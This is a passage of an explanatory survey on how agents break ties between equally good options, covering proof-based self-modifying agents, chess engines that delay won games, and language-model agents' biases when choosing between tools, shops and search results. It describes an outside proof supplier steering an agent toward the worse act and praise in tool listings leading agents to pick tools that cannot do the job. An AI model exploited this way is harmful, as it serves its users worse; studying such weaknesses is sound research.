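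Fallenstein and Soares show that adding the guarantee (step 4) to the agent's axioms makes the system inconsistent, so the agent can justify waiting forever. If the agent uses plain ZFC instead, the five-step proof fails at step 4 and the agent presses the button at once. But the same failure stops the agent from approving even obviously safe changes to its own code, a problem they call the Löbian obstacle. They describe this obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the paradox.

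Using a different system at each step does not avoid the problem. Suppose the first agent's system guarantees the proofs of the second agent's system, which guarantees those of the third, and so on without end, so that no system guarantees itself. Such a series can be consistent, meaning that none of its systems proves a contradiction. But it cannot be sound, which would require everything its systems prove to be true. The five steps still work, so every agent proves that a later one will press, and none does. The theorem in Yudkowsky's note is that systems in a series like this have only nonstandard models, meaning that their axioms hold only in structures with extra "numbers" larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the rest. In such a structure, the button is pressed at a step after every ordinary step.

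### Bad proofs and a tie

The agent waits forever because of two separate features. Removing either one would make the agents in the endless series press the button.

One condition for waiting for ever is that the agent's proof system is unsound. If an agent with a sound system waits, it has a proof that a later version will press the button, and because the system is sound, a later version will, though perhaps after a long time.

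The other is the tie between pressing now and pressing later. Suppose that pressing is worth 1 today, 0.99 tomorrow and a little less each day after that. Every system in the endless series can prove that waiting today brings at most 0.99. Because it is consistent, it can't also prove that waiting is as good as pressing, so the agent presses today. (This doesn't help an agent with an inconsistent system, which can prove that 0.99 is more than 1.)

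Changing the agent's standard of proof from "at least as good as pressing" to "better than pressing" would have the same effect, since nothing is better than meeting the goal completely. The choice between ≥ and > therefore acts as the tie-breaking rule. But a strict standard may also block useful changes. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a self-improving program, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares argue that it may never find such a proof, because it can't rule out that its present proof system is inconsistent. If the system is inconsistent, carrying on might lead the machine to adopt the best possible policy on the basis of a worthless proof.

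The tie is like the one Fred faced when he kept saying "0" forever, because each act of waiting would be harmless if a later version of the agent pressed the button. But Fred was right that no single answer affected his prize, whereas the button agent has proved a false statement.

Suppose the program goes through its possible acts in a fixed order and performs the first one that it can prove leads to its goal. If waiting comes first, it waits for ever, but if pressing comes first, it finds a trivial proof that pressing leads to its goal and presses on the first day.

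Considering pressing before waiting gets the button pressed, but the reasoning is still unsound, and the agent can still fail when it has to judge a program that considers waiting first. Suppose the button is locked on the first day, and the agent can either keep its code or replace it with such a program. Its unsound system proves that both lead to a press. If the replacement comes first on its list of options, the agent adopts it, and nobody ever presses the button.

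It is tempting to dismiss all this because no real machine runs for ever. If the agents knew which step would be the last, the final one would have to press. But an agent that doesn't know could wait for a million steps and then lose power with the button untouched. (Real chess programs have put off winning for more ordinary reasons.)

### How much trust is safe?

One partial solution is a finite series of formal systems. System 0 is ZFC, and each later system guarantees the proofs of the one before it. An agent that starts with system 7 can approve seven rewrites, each to the next system down. If it waits whenever it can, it reaches ZFC and presses the button on the eighth step. If it started with system 1,000, it would press on step 1,001. When it presses therefore depends on the number of the starting system, which has nothing to do with the goal.

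Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, found an infinite series of systems by requiring less trust between them. Each system proves only that the next is consistent. This is enough to trust the next system's proofs of statements such as "at every step, the program leaves the safety switch alone". If such a statement were false, it would fail at some particular step, and the next system could prove that failure by simple calculation. This would contradict its proof of the statement, so the system would be inconsistent.

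No finite record can refute "some later version will press the button", because even after a million steps without a press, one may still come. A deadline removes this difficulty. Anyone can check "a version presses by step 1,000" by running the program for 1,000 steps. Agents that consider waiting first will then wait until step 1,000, when the last one has to press, while agents that consider pressing first will press on step 1. Both meet the goal, so with a deadline the order in which agents consider the acts affects only when the button is pressed.

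Discounting also works, for a similar reason. Fallenstein and Soares show that, if the discount factors have a finite sum, a comparison of two endless reward streams can be rewritten as a statement about every finite stretch of time. Under the usual technical conditions, an agent can then trust its successors' proofs about which act is better.

### Taking $5 instead of $10

Agents that act on proofs can also go wrong when they make only one decision. In the five-and-ten problem, a program can take either $5 or $10, and its goal is to get as much money as possible. In a design by Vladimir Slepnev, the program looks for proofs of how much it would get from each act and takes the act with the higher amount. Fallenstein (2013) explains in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* how such a program can end up with $5.

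In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the program takes the $5, "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" and "if it takes the $10, it gets a million" are both true. Let *P* be the statement "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". Suppose the program first searches for a proof of *P* and takes the $5 if it finds one. It looks for a reason to take the $10 only if that search fails.

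1. If the system proves *P*, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of *P* is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
3. So if the system proves *P*, then *P*. The system can establish this from the program's code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves *P*.

The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

It may not be obvious where the proof in step 4 comes from. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) outlines how such arguments work, using a sentence that refers to itself. Here the sentence *S* would be "if *S* has a proof, then *P*". Suppose that *S* has a proof. The system can check that proof, and combining it with *S* gives a proof of *P*. By step 3, *P* is then true. So if *S* has a proof, then *P*. This is what *S* states, so we have proved *S*, and *P* follows.

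A real program can't search for proofs forever, so it would need a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) provides one, which applies once the limit is large enough. The paper mainly applies it to two programs that each cooperate only if they can prove that the other will. Both find a proof and cooperate, although one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to refuse.

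The agent that takes the $5 goes wrong by treating "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" as information about what would happen if it took the $10. The statement is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Better proofs wouldn't help, because *P* is true and the system may be sound.

The search order decides the outcome. If the program looks first for a proof that the $10 is better, the same argument leads it to take the $10, on the equally vacuous ground that taking the $5 would bring nothing. A consistent system can't prove both statements, because each makes the program do something that falsifies the other. The search order therefore determines which statement is true, and a designer who uses a standard theorem prover may not know that order. The sweetening test would mislead an observer here, because the first program would still take the $5 if the $10 became $1,000, even though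 it prefers more money and there was never a tie.

Someone else could exploit this. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev describes an agent that checks a proof supplied from outside and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious proof searcher gives the agent a valid proof in favour of the worse act, so checking proofs more carefully wouldn't protect it.

### Repairs

Fallenstein points out that a satisficer can avoid the problem. If the program must prove that an act will bring at least $7 before taking it, it can't take the $5, because it would then have proved something false. But the designer has to know where to put the threshold. With a threshold of $4, both acts qualify and the program takes whichever it considers first. A sensible fallback doesn't solve the problem, because a program that takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better can still find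 the self-fulfilling proof.

Slepnev's own repair is called playing chicken. Whenever the program proves that it won't perform some act, it performs that act immediately. Suppose it could prove "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". It can also prove, from the rules of the game, "if it takes the $10, it gets $10". Together these prove that it won't take the $10, so the program would take it, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system can't do that, so it never proves the first statement. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes the general requirement as a willingness to defy a proof about one's own act. The argument assumes that the program's search would find every such proof, but a search with a time limit may well miss some.

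Another proposal hides the program's source code from its theorem prover, so that the prover can't work out what the program will do. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* objects that this brings back a barrier between the agent and the rest of the world. That seems a serious drawback, since these models were meant for agents that can examine and rewrite themselves.

The same comment suggests scoring each act by the highest minimum payoff the program can prove for it. This looks like the neatest repair. The $10 scores at least 10, so the program would take the $5 only if it had proved that taking the $5 brings $10 or more. It would then get only $5, so it would have proved something false, which a sound system rules out. Empty proofs that taking the $10 brings nothing do no harm, because a low guarantee doesn't reduce an act's score.

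### Later work

Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong's theorem rules out an endless series of sound systems that fully guarantee one another, but Fallenstein's series shows that weaker guarantees are possible. Logicians are still working out which guarantees of intermediate strength allow such a series. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) considers guarantees of several strengths and finds that whether an endless series exists can depend on how one encodes it in arithmetic. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) makes the bounded form of Löb's theorem easier to apply by showing that it needs a weaker assumption about how long it takes to check a proof inside the system.

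Replacing proof with probability doesn't automatically help. Fallenstein and Soares report that an early probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues ran into almost the same form of the procrastination paradox. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It can roughly trust its future beliefs, though it expects them to be wrong about certain self-referential sentences. But this result doesn't supply a rule for acting on those beliefs.

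In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove, under several assumptions, that an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. One assumption is very strong, and they compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. If rewriting is as good as staying the same, a tie-breaking rule still decides whether the agent does it. Demski and colleagues expect some limits on self-modification to remain even in better theorems, because an agent can't learn from an endless chain of rewrites whose results it never observes.

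## Chess programs that cannot decide how to win

Chess programs have put off winning for a simpler reason than the program that never presses its button. Many of them score only the result of the game, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. A move that forces checkmate in three moves and one that forces it in five both score 1. Moving a rook one square sideways also scores 1, as long as the win is still available next turn, so these scores give the program no reason to win at one moment rather than another.

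Two rules of chess limit the delay. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, or when both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Shuffling pieces therefore does no harm at first, but can eventually turn a winning position into a draw.

### A network with no record of its moves

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained neural networks to play chess without looking ahead. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a very strong conventional chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The networks learned to predict these estimates. During a game, the network scores every legal move, and the one with the highest predicted chance of winning is played. The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in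 fast online games against people.

Stockfish usually gives its evaluation in hundredths of a pawn, which the researchers converted into a win percentage. When it finds a forced mate, it gives the number of moves instead, and the researchers recorded all of these cases as 100%. Mate in 2 and mate in 20 therefore had the same training label. The networks also sorted percentages into 128 equal bands. The top band starts at about 99.2%, which by the paper's formula takes a lead of about 13 pawns, so many positions with a large lead but no forced mate that Stockfish had found shared a band with forced mates.

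In one published position, a small version of the network was playing White against a person rated 2145. It could have forced mate in three by checking with its knight on h6, but it checked on d6 instead, which forced mate in five. Both moves belonged in the top band, so they had the same label. The network may have scored them slightly differently, but any difference was prediction error, which would then have decided the move.

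Mate in five is still a win, so this move did no harm. On the next turn, though, the program may start a different plan, because its input includes the pieces, the side to move and some counters, but no earlier positions and no record of the five-move plan. Ruoss and colleagues report that the program sometimes played somewhat randomly in such positions, and drew or even lost. A longer game also gives it more chances to go wrong. If each move carries a 1% risk of a serious mistake, three moves carry a 3% risk and fifty carry 39%.

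Their workaround applies when the network's top five moves all score above 99%. They check these scores with Stockfish and, if it confirms them, play whichever of the five Stockfish ranks first. Stockfish searches ahead, so its choices are more consistent from one move to the next. The rule doesn't cover positions where only two or three moves win, and the program can alternate between those too. To deal with repetition, they also set a move's score to 50% if it would bring about a position for the third time. The program still can't plan ahead to stop an opponent from forcing a repetition.

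Human opponents may have hidden the problem by resigning before the largest network had to finish a won game. Its rating against other programs was only 2299, and one of three explanations that Ruoss and colleagues suggest is that people resign hopeless positions while programs play on.

The same fault appeared in SOLIS, a newer system presented by Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues in *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025). SOLIS picks moves by how far they point from losing positions towards winning ones. It searches a few moves ahead, but it also scores all forced mates as 1 and ignores earlier positions. In one drawn game, it had a pawn one step from becoming a queen while its opponent had only a king and pawns. According to the published moves, it could have promoted the pawn on any of its last 38 turns. Instead it moved its king and rook, and the same position kept recurring.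 Hamara and colleagues describe this as a position where every path was winning, and leave adding a preference for shorter wins to future work.

### How winning moves add up to a draw

A chess program that gives every winning move the same score can draw a won game. Suppose White is in position A and can move to B or C. From B, White can move back to A or on to C, and from C, White mates next move. Black's replies make no difference. All these moves keep the win, so each scores 1. If the program breaks ties alphabetically, it moves from A to B, then back to A, and so on until A has occurred three times and Black claims a draw, which scores ½.

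The score of 1 for moving from A to B assumes that White will play well afterwards, but this program, with this tie-breaking rule, will go straight back to A. If we score the move by what the program will actually do next, it is worth only ½. Fred, who kept saying "0" and won nothing, had the same problem. Equal values at each step don't guarantee equal values for whole sequences, and the tie-breaking rule determines which sequence the agent follows.

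Other selection rules do better here. Reverse alphabetical order goes directly from A to C and wins. A program that tosses a coin on each turn returns to A twice with probability 1/16, so it wins 15 games in 16. Randomness does much worse when a plan takes many consecutive moves. Suppose there are two plans of ten moves each, and switching between them means starting again. A program that tosses a coin on every move to choose between them needs 1,023 moves on average to finish one, and has only about a 4% chance of finishing within fifty.

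A program that remembers its plan can carry it out. Remembering only which positions have occurred also helps, because the program can then detect when a repetition would turn its win into a draw. In the small example, the alphabetical program with this more limited memory would shuffle between A and B until one more return to A meant a draw. C would then score higher, so the program would choose it and win at the last opportunity.

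### Leela Chess Zero's shuffling

Leela Chess Zero is a volunteer project that reproduced AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the result, and a search explores the most promising lines. Haque, Wei and Müller note in *On the Road to Perfection?* that the network's input is a sequence of consecutive positions, so it has more history than the DeepMind networks had. Leela still became known for moving its pieces back and forth without making progress in won endgames.

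Oliver Brausch, who wrote the chess program OliThink, posted an example in the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2018). In the game, dated 8 May 2020, Leela version 0.24.1 had White against Stockfish 11, and Brausch judged the position won from move 40. On move 135 Leela promoted a pawn to a rook instead of a queen. On move 143 it let Black capture its last knight, which left a king and rook against a king. That ending never takes more than 16 moves with best play, but Leela mated on move 192, its 49th move after the capture. Brausch remarked that it played well only when the fifty-move rule was close to applying. This is only one game, but a program that gave no weight to speed and took the fifty-move limit into account would play this way.

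The developers had released version 0.25 six days earlier. *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (Leela Chess Zero, 2020) announces support for a "moves left head", an extra output that predicts how much longer the game will last. The developers hoped it would make the search take shorter routes to a win and shuffle less. They also hoped that using it in training games would teach later networks to shuffle less even without the output. They were only starting to train networks that had it. Brian Richardson, a forum user, later wrote in *Lc0 Game Length* that it didn't seem to add playing strength but did reduce the "trolling". That makes sense if Leela had already been winning most of these games, but slowly.

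Tests of skill can miss this behaviour entirely. Haque and colleagues compared Leela's moves with perfect play in all non-trivial endgames with three or four pieces. With a strong network and a search of 400 simulations per move, Leela made 714 mistakes in about 20.7 million positions, or roughly one in 29,000. It made none in the ending with king and rook against king. But they counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result under best play, so a program could get a perfect score in that ending and still take 49 moves to win, or move its pieces back and forth until the game was drawn. They leave open how often a program that always preserves the win would reach the fifty-move limit.

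Discounting would also rank quick wins above slow ones, but the discount can be too large or too small. With a factor of 0.99 per move, mate in three is worth 0.970 and mate in five 0.951, but a certain win in 40 moves is worth only 0.669, so the program would choose a 70% chance of winning at once over it. A factor of 0.999 makes such gambles much less attractive, but mate in three and mate in five are then worth 0.997 and 0.995. Both values fall in the top band of the DeepMind networks, so rounding would make them tie again. Using the number of moves only to choose between equally safe wins avoids both problems.

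### Tables that know who wins

Programmers have solved every chess endgame with up to seven pieces, except positions where castling is still possible, and stored the results in tables. The widely used Syzygy tables come in two kinds. One shows only whether each position is a win, draw or loss with best play. The other gives the distance to zeroing, which is the number of half-moves (moves by one player) until somebody can force a capture, a pawn move or mate. Captures and pawn moves reset the fifty-move counter to zero.

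python-chess's *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing* gives an example with a king, bishop and knight against a lone king. Black is to move and is losing, which the first table records as −2. The second table gives −53. White has nothing to capture and no pawns, so the distance here is the distance to mate, about 27 moves.

With only the first table, White can play any move that leaves Black losing. On most turns several moves qualify, including some that undo the previous one. The table also assumes that the fifty-move counter has just been at zero. If White wastes 24 moves and is still 27 moves from mate, the win will come too late, but the table still shows −2. In *syzygy question*, a programmer posting as bob called this the problem of "progress", in which the program can detect that the position is won but not which moves bring the win closer.

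Leela's training may have had a similar gap. In *Leela endgame training?*, forum user Eric Bonneau wrote that, as he understood it, one series of networks learned from table results once a game was down to five pieces. Those results are accurate, but they are the same for a quick win and a slow one.

The distance table solves the problem by ranking the winning moves. If White always takes the shortest route, the distance falls until there is a capture, a pawn move or mate. Captures and pawn moves can't be reversed. With seven pieces there can be at most five captures, and each pawn can move at most six times, so the game must end.

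Syzygy tables aim for the fastest winning capture, pawn move or mate, which may not be the fastest route to mate that people expect, as Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* explains. A capture by the opponent also resets the fifty-move counter, so the shortest route to a reset can include giving away a piece that White doesn't need. Chessprogramming wiki's *Syzygy Bases* suggests letting the program search freely among the winning moves and follow the distance table only when repetitions or the fifty-move counter show too little progress. The stored distances can also be off by one half-move. According to python-chess, this error and one more wasted half-move may change the result in positions close to the fifty-move limit.

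*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proves that a player who could force a win if there were no repetition rules can also win without any position occurring twice. The paper measures progress by the largest fifty-move count at which a position is winnable. Suppose White can win from some position with the count at 46, but not at 47. Unless the winning move is a capture, a pawn move or mate, it raises the count to 47, so the new position must be winnable at 47 and the measure has gone up. The measure keeps rising along a line of such moves, so White never returns to an earlier position.

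### Indifference or lack of skill

A program that fails to win a won game may also just lack the skill to win it. In seven-piece endgames, the tables can help an observer tell the difference. An indifferent program keeps a winning position after every move without getting closer to mate, until a drawing rule ends the game, while an unskilled program sooner or later plays a move that loses the winning position.

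In 1971 the program Coko III could mate its opponent, the program Genie, in one move. Instead it moved its king back and forth between two squares while Genie promoted a pawn to a queen, and Coko lost. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Coko*, the program rated other moves above the mate, apparently because of a bug. If so, Coko had no tie to break and was probably following a faulty ranking, although its play looked like indifference.

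*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that lacked practice in endgames. Its designers had left the late parts of long games out of its main training targets and reduced the search there, so that noisy positions from very long endings would not dominate the training data. The program then often failed to turn an advantage into a win before the limit on game length, so from the outside it would have looked much like Leela. Unfinished games gave it unreliable training targets, which made its endgames worse, and during the worst period 27–32% of games reached the limit. The program recovered after the designers brought endgames back into training and made several other changes, including discounting, but they made these changes together, so nobody can tell how much discounting contributed.

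Language models show lack of skill more clearly. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) gave 12 models 119 endgames from Chinese chess in which the attacker can force mate. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 22.1% of its attempts when it could see the board after every move. Across all the models, with the board visible, 26.1% of attempts began with the move that a strong program recommended, but only 13.9% of those ended in a win. Only 80 of 8,568 games reached the limit of 40 half-moves. In most of the failures, the defender mated first.

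These positions could hardly have revealed indifference, though. In 106 of the 119, the defender would also have a forced mate if it were their turn, so a wasted move could lose the game. Even a player who cares only about the result has reason to prefer a fast move to a slow one there.

Chess networks that play without search are much more skilled, but some still spread their probability over several moves when one would end the game. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) gives an example from a network that Leela's developers released. Only one of the 24 legal moves gives checkmate. The network assigns that move a probability of 68.7%, and assigns 26.6% to a check that doesn't mate. A program that drew its moves at random from these probabilities would miss the mate nearly a third of the time.

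When the program always plays the most probable move instead, it finds 99.9% of mates in one but only 58.0% of mates in five. Lack of skill explains most of this pattern better than indifference does, since a program that valued fast and slow wins equally should also pass up some mates in one. Playing strength also depends on more than skill at finding single moves. A version that Miłosz and colleagues trained only on puzzles solved 96.8% of them, compared with 93.9% for the original, but lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original.

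In their training games, Miłosz and colleagues reduce the randomness as the result becomes more certain. In the position with one mate, this raises the probability of playing the mate from 68.7% to practically 100%. The program is then less likely to switch between plans in a won position, but its reward still depends only on the result. If its most probable move wins slowly, it will play the slow win more consistently.

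## Language-model agents choosing between equivalent tools and products

A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, just as the chess networks give a probability to each possible move. A language-model agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The model writes some text, and the program treats part of it as an instruction, such as to run a search, call a tool or buy an item. The program carries out the instruction and adds the result to the model's input for the next step.

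Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain how probabilities become acts. The model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Suppose it is about to name one of two weather tools, and scores the first at 2.0 and the second at 1.9. If no other token has a realistic chance, the probability of the first is

e^(2.0/*T*) / (e^(2.0/*T*) + e^(1.9/*T*)),

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the first tool has a 52% chance, and at 0.1 it has a 73% chance. At temperature 0 the program skips the draw and takes the highest score, so a lead of 0.1 decides the matter every time.

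A selection rule can enter this process in several places. The model reads the tools' descriptions in a particular order, and both the order and the wording affect the scores. Above temperature 0, a random number generator also affects the choice. Rounding in the arithmetic changes the scores slightly, which can change the choice when two scores are nearly equal. The loop then magnifies small differences. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, a customer-support agent may ask a clarifying question in one run and check the account in another, and every later step can differ as a result. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, in order to separate variation in the model from variation in its environment.

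### Two identical listings

Agents often find tools in registries, which are public directories where each provider describes its own tool. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested how agents choose when they must call one of two tools from such a list. The main experiments used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, at temperature 0. Wang preregistered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Each trial gave the model a request and two listings, and was run with the listings in both orders.

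When the listings were identical, each model called a tool 72 percentage points more often when it was listed first than when it was listed second, so each chose the first tool about 86% of the time. At temperature 0 there is no random draw, so the other 14% of choices probably came from differences between the requests or the tools' names.

In earlier exploratory trials with neutral listings, models from OpenAI and DeepSeek chose the first tool 80% to 97% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the second, choosing the first only 21% of the time.

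Wang then added praise to one of the listings. A description with four kinds of praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", gained 44 points with nano and 43 with mini. Praise that gave no checkable information worked at least as well as a specification that did. A single superlative raised nano's picks by 31 points, and a technical detail such as the resolution of the forecast grid raised them by 28. (The figures are provisional, because two raters had still to check that the phrases of praise made no factual claims.)

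Praise also sometimes led the models to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. When the task needed, for example, an email to 120 people and one tool had a limit of 3 recipients, nano chose the inadequate tool 16% of the time without praise and 51% with it. Mini's rate rose from 0% to 21%. But neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much praise it had.

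The 51% mostly reflects the order of the tools rather than random choice. On Wang's figures, nano chose the adequate tool in these trials about 85% of the time when that tool came second and about 14% of the time when it came first, a difference of 71 percentage points.

When prose descriptions included praise, nano picked the correct tool 49% of the time. Removing the praise raised this to 84%. Structured fields, which list each tool's limits in a fixed format instead of in prose, raised it to 75% with the praise kept and 88% with the praise removed. The fields therefore helped mainly by reducing the effect of the praise. They also cut the lean towards the second position from 71 points to 20.

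### Five tools for the same job

In practice, providers of the same service usually list it under different names and descriptions. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, collected ten groups of five APIs, which are services that a program can call over the internet. Every API in a group could answer the same 100 requests. The researchers ran each request five times, rotating the list so that each API came first once.

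Their measure of bias compares a model's picks with an even split:

δ = ½ × the sum, over the five APIs, of |share of picks − 1/5|.

They calculate δ once for the APIs and once for the five positions in the list, then average the two. A model that always calls the same API scores 0.8 for APIs and 0 for positions, while one that always calls the first API on the list scores 0 for APIs and 0.8 for positions, so both average 0.4.

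Seven models had averages between 0.25 and 0.38. Blankenstein and colleagues take this to mean roughly 30–40% of the picks would have to change to make the split even. That seems to understate the bias, since a completely rigid model can score only 0.4. The separate scores for APIs and positions are more informative. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.25 for APIs and 0.50 for positions, while Qwen3 235B scored 0.33 and 0.17. In most groups, a model favoured either one API or certain list positions, and position had more influence when no API stood out.

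When several APIs did the same job, the best predictor of which one a model chose was how closely the wording of the API's description matched the request. Replacing the descriptions and parameter notes with random text shifted about 45% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices, while changing only the names had smaller and less consistent effects. But the seven features measured, including this match, explained less than 40% of the variation. Familiarity also affected the choice. After extra training on text full of references to one API, a small Qwen model chose that API 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6%.

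Higher temperatures reduced the bias only modestly, and rewording the instructions changed which tools a model favoured without making its choices even. Splitting the decision into two steps worked. A smaller model first lists the tools that can handle the request, and an ordinary program then picks one at random, with equal chances. More than 99% of the listed tools could do the job, though the smaller model left out about 11% of the suitable ones. GPT-4.1 mini's picks became nearly even in the groups the researchers illustrate, except for one weather service it still underused.

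This remedy gives the agent an explicit tie-breaking rule, which the model lacked. It is fair to the providers, but it suits the user only if the tools are equivalent. If one is faster or more reliable and the shortlist doesn't reflect this, the random draw will usually select a worse tool.

### Shops and search results

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, sent agents built on 17 models to a simulated online shop. Each agent had two products open in separate browser tabs and had to put one in the cart. In the first condition, the products differed in rating and price. In the second, they had the same rating. In the third, the researchers edited the pages of the pairs from the second condition so that the prices matched too.

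The table shows how many percentage points an agent's chance of buying a product rose if it had viewed that product first. A negative number means the agent favoured the product it viewed second.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +89 | +92 | +93 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35 | −54 | −43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 | −11 | −47 |
| GPT-4o | −10 | −27 | −40 |
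| GPT-5 | +17 | −2 | −5 |

Viewing order had a statistically significant effect on 4 of the 17 models with ordinary pairs, and on 13 when the products' ratings and prices matched. Twelve of those 13 favoured the product they viewed second. Among 30 people who made the same decisions with ordinary pairs, order had an effect of 4 points, which could have been chance. Cherep and colleagues didn't test people on the matched pairs, where order could have affected choices most.

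A website's name can have a similar influence. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, let agents built on 12 models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. They compared results from different websites that met the same requirements, and rotated the lists to compare any two results at the same position. Every model favoured some websites and avoided others, and the models mostly agreed on which. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target. Ten favoured Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

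These leanings also affected choices between unequal results. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one of the two. The typical model selected the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a website the model favoured and the better one came from a website it avoided. It did so 2% of the time when the websites were swapped, and 19% of the time when both websites were neutral.

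Hiding the source weakened the preference, and putting a favoured website's name on the same content made the agent more likely to choose it. Song and colleagues suggest that the name serves as a shortcut. If one website's results were usually better in training, a model may learn to judge results by their website, and may assume that results from that site meet requirements the page doesn't mention. On this explanation, the agent uses the name as evidence, possibly poor evidence, so it is choosing rather than picking.

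### Forty-eight songs

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) seems at first to contradict these findings. In its experiment, each agent saw the titles of 48 newly written songs, selected four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend them. In the condition without social influence, each agent saw the titles in a new random order, and most of the 13 models spread their selections almost evenly over the 48 positions. Only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini favoured the top of the list, and only modestly. People in Music Lab, a similar experiment from 2006, favoured the top much more strongly.

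Hashemi and colleagues suggest that people lack the mental resources to go through all 48 song titles. Someone who reads down a list and stops after finding a few promising songs will favour the top of the list, as will any search that stops at the first acceptable option. A language model, however, processes the whole list before it answers.

This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments differed in other ways. The people listened to real songs by unknown bands and could sample as many as they liked, whereas the agents read lyrics and had to choose exactly four.

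It also doesn't explain why position mattered so little here and so much in Wang's trials. The most likely reason is that the titles were not equivalent. Each agent had a persona with favourite kinds of music, and a title such as "Electric Soulmates" suits some tastes better than others. The models also seem to have had stronger shared preferences among the songs than people did, which would leave less room for position to affect their choices. On a scale where 0 means that every song is equally popular and values near 1 mean that a few songs get almost all the choices, the models averaged 0.45 without social influence and people averaged 0.19.

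Early chance differences mattered far more once agents could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song. In one condition the list was also sorted by these counts, which all started at zero, and the experimenters broke ties at random. With Gemma 3 4B, the songs' shares among the first 30 agents then predicted their shares among later agents almost perfectly (correlation 0.998), while their popularity without social influence hardly predicted them (0.118). Later agents were choosing songs because of early leads that owed little to the songs' appeal. Hashemi and colleagues warn that even a slight preference for songs at the top could lead a whole group to choose whatever happened to be there early on.

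### Rounding and other people's requests

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where it always picks the highest-scoring token. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test in which Qwen3-235B was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

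All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, which included the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At the next token, 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, and they must have had nearly equal scores for rounding to switch them. The 992 answers then split again at later near-ties.

Rounding can have this effect because computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, does the same after adding the second 4, and ends with 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Another option that scores 1,000 would tie in the first case and lose in the second.

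Thinking Machines Lab attributes the varying order to how servers batch requests from many users. The size of the batch affects how the graphics chip divides up its sums, so the number of other people using the service at that moment can determine which of two nearly equal tokens the model writes. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because the chip's many cores work at once and finish at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation because the calculations that produce a model's answer normally come out exactly the same if the chip receives exactly the same batch of work.

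The researchers rewrote the relevant calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers then came out identical. The change made the system slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate speed test. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation and builds on the fix in SGLang, a program for running language models. The fix makes the outcome of a near-tie repeatable but no less arbitrary, because it still depends on the order chosen for adding the numbers.

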